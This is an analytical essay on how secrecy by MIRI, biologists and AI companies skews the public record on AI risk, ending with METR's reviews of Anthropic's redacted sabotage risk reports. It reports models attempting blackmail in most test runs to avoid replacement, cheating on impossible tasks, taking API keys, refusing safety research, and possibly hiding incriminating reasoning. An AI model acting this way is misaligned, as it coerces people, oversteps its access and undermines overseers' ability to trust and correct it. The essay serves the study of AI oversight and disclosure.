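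MIRI's own reasoning does not quite fit this circular pattern. Soares wrote in 2018 that the danger of helping capability research mattered less if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was close, because MIRI's theoretical insights would then arrive too late to make much difference. Soares did rely on near timelines to explain why MIRI was in a hurry and did not want to spend time writing papers. Taylor's objection works best against someone whose only stated reasons for expecting such AI soon are private technical ones.

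The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that people on both sides of such disputes feel silenced. He compared Taylor's argument to an essay that lists the social pressures that make Americans support the Democratic Party, without considering whether similar pressures make others support the Republicans. Such pressures may well exist, but a list from one side can't show which way opinion leans overall. Taylor accepted that people also face pressure toward mainstream opinions, including longer timelines, and said it could be modelled along with the rest.

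The commenter Vaniver gave an example in which secrecy has the opposite effect to the one Taylor feared. Alice believes that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe, but she avoids discussing this in public in case terrorists take an interest. Someone else publishes a post arguing that such weapons are very hard to use and that spending on countermeasures is a waste. Alice knows of a method that would refute the post, but describing it would mean publishing a recipe. She would rather let the public believe something false, so she leaves the reassuring post unanswered.

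Readers who don't know that some safety researchers keep capability ideas private will treat their silence about a post as stronger evidence that it is correct than it is. Suppose that in an open field, experts rebut 80 percent of mistaken posts and 10 percent of correct ones. The lack of a rebuttal then favours a post being correct by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5. If secrecy cuts the first figure to 20 percent, the ratio falls to 0.9 to 0.8, or about 1.1, and the lack of a rebuttal is almost no evidence that a post is correct.

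Vaniver's example assumes that Alice is right, while Taylor was worried about people whose secret reasons are bad. In both cases, an outsider sees an expert who disagrees and won't explain. As a partial solution, another commenter suggested that forecasters could publish their estimates and say roughly how much they rely on private technical views and how much on public evidence, such as how long earlier technologies took to develop. If a forecaster said that 30 percent of the case was private, critics could still examine the other 70 percent.

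AI has since advanced much faster than many of the doubters expected, and one participant in the discussion admitted six years later to having been far too pessimistic about its practical effects. That counts in favour of the people who predicted rapid progress, but it does not show that their secret reasons were good, since a correct forecast can rest on a mistaken argument. The recent progress also came from deep learning, while MIRI's main private project had been a search for an alternative to it.

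### Lessons from biosecurity

Biologists have more experience of withholding dangerous findings, and one case shows what can happen when someone in Alice's position is mistaken. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal let them withhold the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), this also severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a treatment. Until other laboratories received samples of the bacteria and tested them, the public had an alarming conclusion without the data that would have corrected it. The tests showed that the toxin resembled known types more closely than its discoverers had thought, and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

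Secrecy in biology can also hide real dangers. In 2001 an Australian group reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice, and some scientists feared that a similar change would let smallpox escape its vaccine. Lewis and colleagues mention stories from the time about other researchers who got surprising and possibly hazardous results, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, the public record is missing an unknown number of alarming findings. The mousepox paper helped prompt work on drugs against smallpox, a benefit the unpublished results could not have had.

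Lewis and colleagues advise researchers who are unsure how dangerous information is to lean toward caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. That may be the right way to prevent attacks, but it makes the record harder to interpret, because people will withhold information about doubtful threats along with real ones, and outsiders will not be able to find out which are which. Lewis and colleagues recognise this problem and add that information clarifying how serious a hazard is can be very valuable.

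People in the field complain about the effect on policy. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* quotes one of its author's mentors as saying that advocates "cannot fully disclose their reasoning", and that this was making others suspicious and leading to a backlash. The post's example is stockpiling powered respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1 percent of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and they would last about five years. To justify that expense, advocates would have to explain why some future pathogen could defeat ordinary protective equipment and cause irreversible destruction, which are the details they are most reluctant to discuss.

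The experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours disagreed about whether such caution did more good than harm. One said secrecy caused people to underestimate some risks and overestimate others, and encouraged skepticism and even ridicule. Another thought even a vague warning could be dangerous, citing the early 1940s, when the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was one of the most closely guarded secrets. Someone who takes that view will withhold the conclusion as well as the evidence, so if the danger is real, the public record will understate it.

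As at MIRI, fear of misuse is only one of the reasons work goes unshared. A grantmaker who replied to the post about biosecurity said that lack of time, donor relations and public relations also kept their organisation from sharing its work, and that these obstacles would be easier to remove.

The comparison with AI has limits. Other laboratories could settle the question about toxin H by testing a physical sample. An argument that some future AI design would be dangerous can't be tested this way until someone builds the system, which the researcher wants to avoid. But few ideas about AI are as close to a finished weapon as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, so the case for withholding them is often more speculative.

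### Whether a trusted arbiter could help

If Alice can't explain herself to everyone, she might explain herself to one person her critics trust, and that person could tell the public whether she has a good argument. Participants in the 2019 discussion considered this but doubted that the field had any arbiter everyone would accept. One pointed out that people often trust a particular expert for private reasons. But two people who disagree might still find a third they both trust.

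An arbiter can catch mistakes. Kwa described one conversation in which Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the team, pointed out enough problems with its work that Kwa would have left the project sooner if Kwa had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to promise easy discoveries.

Convincing the public is harder, because the arbiter's verdict is another claim they can't check. Suppose outsiders think there is a 40 percent chance that Alice's argument is sound. If the arbiter approves 90 percent of sound arguments and 30 percent of unsound ones, a favourable verdict should raise their estimate to 67 percent. If the arbiter shares Alice's assumptions and approves 70 percent of unsound arguments, their estimate should rise only to 46 percent. Alice could also consult several people and name only those who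 agreed with her. To prevent this, she and her critics would have to choose the arbiter together beforehand and agree to publish the verdict either way.

They could also check how often the arbiter has been right about things anyone can verify. One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours had tried this informally with a few people who had become very influential in biosecurity through their concern about hazardous information. On subjects where the expert could evaluate their reasoning, these people made too many errors to deserve that much trust. Outside reviewers now play a similar role for some AI companies, with access to text that the public can't see.

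A researcher can also show that a secret exists without revealing it, by demonstrating what the idea makes possible or by doing public work that is impressive in the same way as the private work is supposed to be. MIRI had some public work of this kind, including a well-regarded theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. That was a reason to think its staff were capable, but it couldn't show that any particular secret was correct. Donor support couldn't show this either, because donors may back talented people who are trying something difficult before seeing any results. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, the same year MIRI lost faith in its main private project.

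### Which way the withheld ideas push

Safety researchers who keep capability ideas private withhold their detailed arguments but often still make their conclusions public, and these have separate effects. Suppose they privately hold ten independent arguments that the risk is high. Each would have a log-likelihood ratio of +0.4 if it were sound, but open criticism would show that only four are, so the full evidence is worth +1.6. If the researchers say nothing, the public record understates the evidence for high risk by that amount.

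If the researchers announce all ten conclusions without the arguments, the result depends on how far readers trust them. A reader who trusts them completely counts +4.0 and overestimates the evidence by 2.4. One who ignores unsupported claims still underestimates it by 1.6, and one who takes secrecy as a sign of a weak case underestimates it by more. A reader who guessed that four in ten were sound would get the total right without knowing which four. The toxin H case shows why that guess matters, but nobody has a good basis for making it about AI.

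Withholding ideas that would make AI more capable biases the public record toward complacency about what models can do, because those ideas are a reason to expect more dangerous abilities sooner. Accounts from MIRI suggest that its own contribution to this bias is small. Secrecy also biases the record toward complacency about how models behave, if a researcher can't describe a possible failure without describing the design that would produce it. This second bias matters less than it did in 2018, because researchers can now look for many kinds of bad behaviour in existing models and publish what they find.

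Secrecy makes the public record too alarming when it hides a safety technique that works, and too reassuring when it hides one that failed. MIRI's exception for useful results favoured publishing successes, which would make the record too reassuring, but its announcement that its main project had failed partly offset this.

The effect is least certain for claims about the long run, where claims made without evidence have the most influence and readers differ most in how much they trust the people making them. MIRI has since turned to persuading the public, and now makes its case for expecting catastrophe from AI in a published book. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, critics questioned whether that case still held now that developers build AI with deep learning. Sabien defended it, and neither side appealed to secret research.

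## Commercial secrecy inside AI companies

MIRI kept its research private partly out of fear that publishing it would speed up AI. An AI company also has a product to sell, so its managers, lawyers and product teams have commercial reasons to care what its researchers publish. Suppose a researcher at such a company suspects that a new training method makes a model better at long tasks but also more likely to hide its mistakes. The public will learn this only if the company funds the study and its reviewers approve the paper without cutting the part about hidden mistakes.

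Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, drew on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways in which a firm can interfere with evidence about risk:

- *information generation*: influencing which studies happen and how;
- *information visibility*: controlling who sees the results, inside and outside the firm;
- *perceived credibility*: shaping how far people trust the evidence;
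- *acknowledgment*: avoiding or limiting any recognition of the risk.

In the example, the company could refuse to pay for the study, keep the result in an internal file, dismiss the test as unrealistic, or leave the problem out of its list of known risks. Of these, only keeping the result in an internal file is secrecy in the ordinary sense. If nobody runs the study, no unpublished finding biases the public record, and the company knows as little as the public does.

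### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely. One current researcher could not imagine the company now giving away its 2017 work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

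Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers with innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini model look bad beside its rivals. Withholding an innovation biases the record toward complacency about what models can do. Withholding evidence that Gemini is less capable than a rival has the opposite effect, because outsiders then overestimate Gemini's abilities. If a paper shows that Gemini is less safe than a rival, withholding it biases the record toward complacency about Gemini's behaviour.

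An embargo does less lasting damage to the public record than a ban. If a company writes 20 strategic papers a year and holds each for six months, about 10 are unpublished at any time, but all come out eventually. The record is always half a year behind, which matters most for capabilities because they change fastest.

When a paper needs several approvals, each reviewer's mild reluctance to publish bad news can add up to a strong filter. Suppose three reviewers decide independently, and each approves 80 percent of ordinary papers and 60 percent of embarrassing ones. All three would approve about 51 percent of the ordinary papers but only 22 percent of the embarrassing ones. The effect is probably smaller in practice because reviewers talk to one another, but a company can still suppress much of its bad news without any reviewer intending to.

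The evidence comes mostly from anonymous scientists speaking to one newspaper, and nobody has published a count of the papers DeepMind blocked. The company said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to outside research (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The publication rules may also affect who works there. An analysis by the data company Zeki, reported by Nolan, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers thought the rules may have made the company less attractive to people who want to do research, though staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

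Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that AI companies, not just DeepMind, were keeping private some research they might once have shared. Critics have worried mostly about harm to science. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily under the new rules.

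### Counting what companies publish

A study of published papers can show which subjects companies neglect, but not why. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and models' ability to persuade people, and found them in 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'.

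After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues credited the companies with eight papers on misinformation and the universities with 53. Companies have the logs that show how people use their products, so they are in the best position to do this research. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies also have the least incentive to do it, because detailed logs could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation that would expose them to lawsuits.

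But the gap between 4 and 6 percent is small, and university researchers have no product to protect. The companies wrote less than half as many papers overall as the universities, but nearly as many about false statements and coding errors (24 against 28). This makes a general policy of hiding product faults unlikely. The count also leaves out system cards, where companies discuss some of these risks. DeepMind's publications did fall particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues thought the company might be holding papers back, but they also thought it had moved from pure research toward building Gemini. If so, its staff may have had fewer papers to publish.

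Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include requiring companies to run certain experiments. This would help with neglected subjects, unlike a rule about publishing existing results.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly. Its average score rose from 37 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. In 2024 companies had to submit their own reports to take part, and many disclosed information in them for the first time. In 2025 six of the thirteen companies did not submit a report, and Wan and colleagues had to search for the information themselves. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

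| Topic | Average score in 2025, percent |
|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15 |
| Risks | 32 |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37 |
| Capabilities | 40 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 |

The scores behind the averages vary widely between companies. On risks, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60 percent of the available points, Google 20 percent and xAI none. A company earns the point for publishing a risk evaluation whether the result is alarming or reassuring, so a low score shows that evidence is missing but not which way its absence biases the public record.

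Two of the gaps probably bias the record in a particular direction. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure capabilities. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than it should, so leaving out the overlap makes models look more capable than they are. Companies also didn't publish enough for outsiders to repeat their tests of the models' safeguards, so the public cannot fully check a company's reassuring claim that its safeguards work.

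### Changes that companies do not announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes close to measuring separate publication rates for good and bad news. Zhu examined safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from the company's own account of each revision.

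Companies failed to identify 64 percent of the important changes by a strict standard, or 30 percent if a vague mention is enough. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70 percent of the weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

Out of 100 such changes, about 75 would be weakenings and 25 strengthenings. The companies would announce about 22 of the weakenings and 12 of the strengthenings. Someone who read only the announcements would think roughly 65 percent of the changes were weakenings, when the true share was 75 percent. This is a modest bias toward complacency, and anyone can correct it by comparing the old and new documents.

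That comparison is not always possible. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a changed one under the same address or version label. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision to its main framework. But it has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can see that document's list of changes but can't check it. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

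Companies may not be doing this deliberately. The staff who write a change list may mention only the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. Zhu points out that such oversights would explain gaps in the lists but not why weakenings go unannounced more often. The result is still tentative, because language models did most of the coding and no person other than Zhu checked it independently.

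### The penalty for candour

A company that publishes an alarming result may suffer for it while a competitor with the same problem does not. In May 2025 Anthropic released a system card for its model Claude Opus 4 that described a test in which the model worked at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs it tried to blackmail the engineer, even though the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

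Headlines reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, had resorted to blackmail, and many left out that the engineer it threatened was fictional, a detail explained in the articles. A month later, Anthropic published results for other developers' models in a similar scenario. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, as often as Claude Opus 4 did, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. These models were not in the earlier headlines because their developers had published no blackmail tests. A reader who ranked companies by the number of failures they had published would have rated Anthropic worst, mainly because it had looked for the problem and reported it.

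A penalty for candour is a disclosure cost like the one in Verrecchia's model, but it applies only to bad results, so it biases the record toward complacency about how models behave. It can also discourage companies from testing, since a company that never runs a blackmail test has no embarrassing result from it to publish or hide.

The size of the penalty is hard to estimate. Anthropic kept publishing alarming results after 2025, and Zeki found that the company hired 22 researchers and engineers that year for every one who left, a far better ratio than OpenAI's or Meta's. The coverage evidently did not stop it from recruiting. A frightening result can also benefit a company by making it look honest and its model look clever.

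The legal incentives are mixed as well. A company's records of harm can help people who sue it, and Strauss and colleagues give this as the reason for corporate silence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that openness could also protect careful developers in court, if someone independent verifies what they publish. Companies with poor safety practices would have more to fear from openness, so they have a stronger reason to stay quiet.

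### What former employees may say

When a company blocks a paper, the researcher may still leave and describe the finding, but OpenAI's exit agreement discouraged this. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

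The agreement's nondisclosure terms applied to good and bad news alike, but its non-disparagement clause forbade only criticism. A former employee could say that OpenAI's safety work was excellent but not that it was careless, so the clause made alarming opinions less likely to be published without affecting reassuring ones. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause requiring the employee to keep the agreement's terms "now and forever" confidential. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders had no reason to suspect that it explained the silence of people who had signed it.

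In a reply reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents with such terms carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. But according to The Decoder, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and told Vox about the clauses. Another former employee, Jacob Hilton, had signed about a year earlier and spoke publicly after the story broke.

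OpenAI then removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their claim that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for taking concerns to federal regulators, and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

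That October OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it replaced the three-page original with a much fuller version. Staff may now report concerns to any outside authority without telling the company first. But OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of its technology to US national security. The policy also lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. When OpenAI reviews a safety concern, it checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, but nothing in the policy requires it to publish its findings.

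The changes therefore made it safer for employees to tell officials what they know, but only slightly safer to tell the public. Employees can now criticise their company in general terms, but the test result or internal memo behind the criticism often remains confidential. This is one reason the people who resigned with public warnings in 2026 offered so little evidence.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, assessed OpenAI's whistleblowing policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, but found no binding language that would let employees enforce its promises against retaliation beyond what the law already provides. At that time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies lobbied against laws with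 whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

### What the law lets companies keep back

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require them to list every change, a gap Zhu wants lawmakers to close. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so companies are in roughly the same position as Grossman's apple sellers, who may stay silent but may not lie.

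Companies have a duty to justify each cut they make to these documents, so readers can learn something from the redactions. If a company cites public safety for a cut in a section on biological weapons, readers may suspect that the model can do something dangerous. If it cites trade secrets, they learn much less, because a secret training method could be good or bad news. But a company has to explain a cut only as far as the reason for it allows, so it may say least about its most sensitive redactions. Outside reviewers have read some of the removed passages.

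Other information goes only to officials. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Both the incident reports and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

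The European Union has a similar arrangement under its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks, any updates to them, and detailed reports on their most advanced models. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public may get a summary of the frameworks and reports, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. EU law requires officials to keep the trade secrets they receive confidential.

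Some companies had already made voluntary promises of this kind. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more protection than the company's second level, and DeepMind said it "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reached a critical capability and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with.

Keeping incident reports confidential makes the public record too reassuring, because every report describes something that went wrong and companies do not have to report uneventful months. The laws that require these reports may still make the public safer, since officials can act on what they learn. These laws may also lead companies to look harder for problems.

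### Secrecy that protects the public

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how testers got past a model's filters would help others misuse it, and a diagram of the defences around a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, would help a thief. Publishing a new training method may let a less careful developer build a more dangerous model. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress, which is much the same argument that MIRI made.

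These reasons justify withholding methods more often than they justify withholding results. A company can say that a model helped novices with seven of ten steps in a dangerous procedure without naming the steps. It can report that attackers got past a filter in 4 percent of attempts without publishing the prompts. It can also delay publication until it has fixed the fault.

Public safety gives a company little reason to block a paper only because it shows that a rival's model is better, or to leave a weakened promise out of a list of changes. But one document may contain both dangerous information and something embarrassing, and the company decides what to remove. If it removes only the dangerous information, the public record still makes AI capabilities look less worrying than they are, but the public may be better off.

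### Which way each kind of claim leans

Commercial secrecy hides good news as well as bad, and the balance differs between the four kinds of claim about AI risk.

| Kind of claim | Alarming evidence that companies withhold | Reassuring evidence that companies withhold | Likely tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do | New methods, stronger internal systems | Capability shortfalls, inflated test scores | Complacency about the newest systems, possibly alarm about released ones |
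| How models behave | Failures in internal tests | Alignment methods that work | Complacency |
| How well safeguards work | Ways around them, incidents, weakened commitments | Details of security measures | Probably complacency |
| What will happen in the long run | Research plans, criticism by staff | Progress on alignment, obstacles to further advances | Unclear |

Secrecy affects the record on capabilities differently before and after a model's release. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, and companies guard their newest methods most closely, so the record probably understates what the best systems can do. After release, flattering scores may make a model seem more capable than it is, until members of the public try it and find the shortfalls that the company didn't report.

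The main argument that secrecy makes the public record too reassuring about how models behave is that companies are penalised for candour. A company may keep a good alignment method from competitors and still advertise that its model is well behaved. It has no comparable reason to advertise that the model is deceptive. Companies do publish such results, as Anthropic did with its blackmail test, so the bias is far from total.

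Similarly, a company that conceals the details of its security safeguards can still tell the public that they are strong, without giving evidence. News of a weakness is less likely to get out in any form. Readers who ignore unsupported claims will not be reassured, and they may end up more worried than they should be if the undisclosed safeguards are good.

Long-run forecasts depend less on what companies keep secret, and those secrets could shift the forecasts in either direction. Unpublished advances suggest that very powerful systems will arrive sooner, while unpublished alignment methods suggest that people will be better prepared for them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of either they have.

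## What outside reviewers found behind the redactions

Some outsiders have read what AI companies removed from their risk reports, including staff at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. METR's staff sign nondisclosure agreements, so they can't repeat the missing text, but they can usually say whether it changed their minds and in which direction. If companies were hiding their worst evidence, these reviewers should be more worried than the public.

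### Four tests for a redaction

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acting on its own with the wrong aims would contribute to a later catastrophe. Before publishing, Anthropic showed the reviewers the full text alongside the version with its proposed cuts, and asked for public comment on both the argument and the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out four tests for the redactions:

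- scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much;
- justification: whether the reviewers agreed with the company's stated reasons;
- balance: whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in openness;
- materiality: whether the missing text mattered to any of the reviewers' substantive disagreements with the report.

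The materiality test comes closest to measuring bias, but it is narrow. Under a strict reading, a hidden passage would be immaterial if it were the main reason a reviewer *agreed* with the company, even though the public would be missing important reassuring evidence.

METR also reported on that kind of passage in the pilot. The cuts were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered the company's training data filtering, its training methods, differences between model generations, and the state of its internal research. The reviewers thought the cuts were justified on balance and considered only two sets of details material: an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up the computing behind Claude Opus 4, and some differences between that model and its successor, Opus 4.1. Both supported Anthropic's case. The reviewers relied on redacted information when they agreed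 that the risk from Opus 4.1 was also low, though they couldn't directly verify the computing estimates. The public had less reason to accept that conclusion, so these cuts biased the public record slightly toward alarm.

The pilot also brought out bad news that had been missing from the public record because Anthropic had made a mistake, apparently not because it was hiding anything. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested the models. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR published its list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. To check the answers, it interviewed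 one employee who had not seen them, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### Five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in March METR published its findings. Anthropic had labelled four of the public version's five redactions "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the intellectual property label was generally appropriate, although one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive. The reviewers would have added "operational security" to the public safety label.

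In all five cases, METR thought that publication would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought the company could have released some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

That is evidence against the suspicion that redactions usually hide something terrible. But it covers only five passages in a report from one company, Anthropic, which knew that outsiders would read them. A company with a damaging result would be more likely to leave it out of the report than to write it up and redact it.

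The four tests also did not cover most of what Anthropic told the reviewers. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. Some of the answers changed its assessment but never appeared in Anthropic's report, and METR did not review whether the company should have included them.

### Counting the answers by direction

METR tried to mark each place in its review where non-public information had shaped its opinion. It marked seven, and in each case the information came from private correspondence rather than the redacted passages.

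| Subject | What Anthropic told the reviewers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks that might reward power-seeking | Further results from automated scans and human checks | Reassuring |
| Refusals to help with AI safety research | Why the new model refused less often | Reassuring |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | The model generally does reason about its cheating in writing | Reassuring |
| A test of deliberate but very rare failures | The model's score was low | Reassuring |
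| Changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 | Details of the changes | Worrying |
| Taking API keys, the codes that give software access to online services | More about this tendency, which had no clear source | Worrying |
| A test of carrying out hidden side tasks | The test had flaws, and the model probably does worse than reported | Mixed |

Of the seven points, four were reassuring, two were concerning and one was mixed. The mixed point slightly reduced the reviewers' worry about the model's ability to act unnoticed, but slightly raised their expectation that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected errors. The first point was also partly worrying because Anthropic disclosed that its scan had failed on 4 percent of the training tasks, though a human check of those tasks removed most of the doubt.

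The reassuring and worrying findings differ less in importance than in number. The scan results reduced one objection from "significant" to "minor", and the other three reassuring answers removed minor objections. But METR concluded from the changes in scale and training, and from its own tests, that the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 was not strong evidence about Opus 4.6. The API keys were one of several examples of bad behaviour behind a significant objection that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other problems of similar severity. Even so, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

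The count is weak evidence that Anthropic was holding back more good news than bad, which would have made its report more alarming. Only six points had a clear direction. If each were equally likely to go either way, four or more would be reassuring about 34 percent of the time.

The seven points are also not a random sample. Reviewers ask about claims they doubt, which tend to be the ones whose published evidence looks thin. If the company has better evidence on file, it comes out when they ask. Reviewers don't ask about claims that already look well supported, so any bad results the company has on those claims are likely to stay hidden.

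Companies also have a reason to answer most fully when the answer helps them. Suppose reviewers raise ten doubts, and the company's files hold reassuring answers to five and worrying answers to the other five. If the company passes on 80 percent of the reassuring answers and 40 percent of the worrying ones, the reviewers will receive four reassuring answers and two worrying ones, the same split as in the Opus 4.6 review. That split therefore can't rule out selective disclosure, though nothing shows that Anthropic did this, and it did admit to the failed scans and the flawed test.

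OpenAI's private replies to a similar list of assumptions also increased METR's confidence in its tests of GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Each assumption must be true for the results to be trusted, so confirming it can only reassure. Sato, who works at METR, listed what the published GPT-5 evaluation left out: details of the list, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report. None of this affected the conclusions or the tone.

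Two small events during the Opus 4.6 review, however, are what one would expect from a company that finds good news easier to publish. After reading a draft of the review, Anthropic added information to its own report about one of the seven points, the reassuring low score on the test of rare failures. When Anthropic checked the review for confidential material, METR reworded one passage to reveal less about the changes in scale and training, one of the two worrying points. The lost detail was not essential to any major conclusion, and two events are too few to estimate a publication rate.

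Revision also affects which of the reviewers' objections readers see. Between its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because Anthropic had changed the text. METR published both reviews and recommends the earlier one, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. In the 2025 pilot, the objections fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor by publication. Corrections like these improve the public record, but someone who reads only the final documents will think the company's original case was stronger than it was.

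A better count would cover every question. Reviewers could write down their questions before seeing any private material, then publish how much each answer changed their views, including the answers that made no difference.

### A report with nothing blacked out

A document can have no redactions and still depend on evidence the public can't see. In May 2026 METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, which argued that the model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on specific redactions, but that the argument relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of 16 employees.

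METR accepted the conclusion but judged the published evidence inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic privately shared more about how its staff used the model and what mistakes the model made, which pointed to a lower risk. This still wasn't enough, so the reviewers also relied on their own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

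The evidence withheld here would have strengthened the company's case, so leaving it out made the risk look greater. The private details of the survey weakened the company's case. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic had already disclosed that five of the 16 employees first gave answers suggesting that it might, and that the company then followed up with them. The company reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

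The reviewers also read the questionnaire, where the lowest option was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people toward a low estimate.

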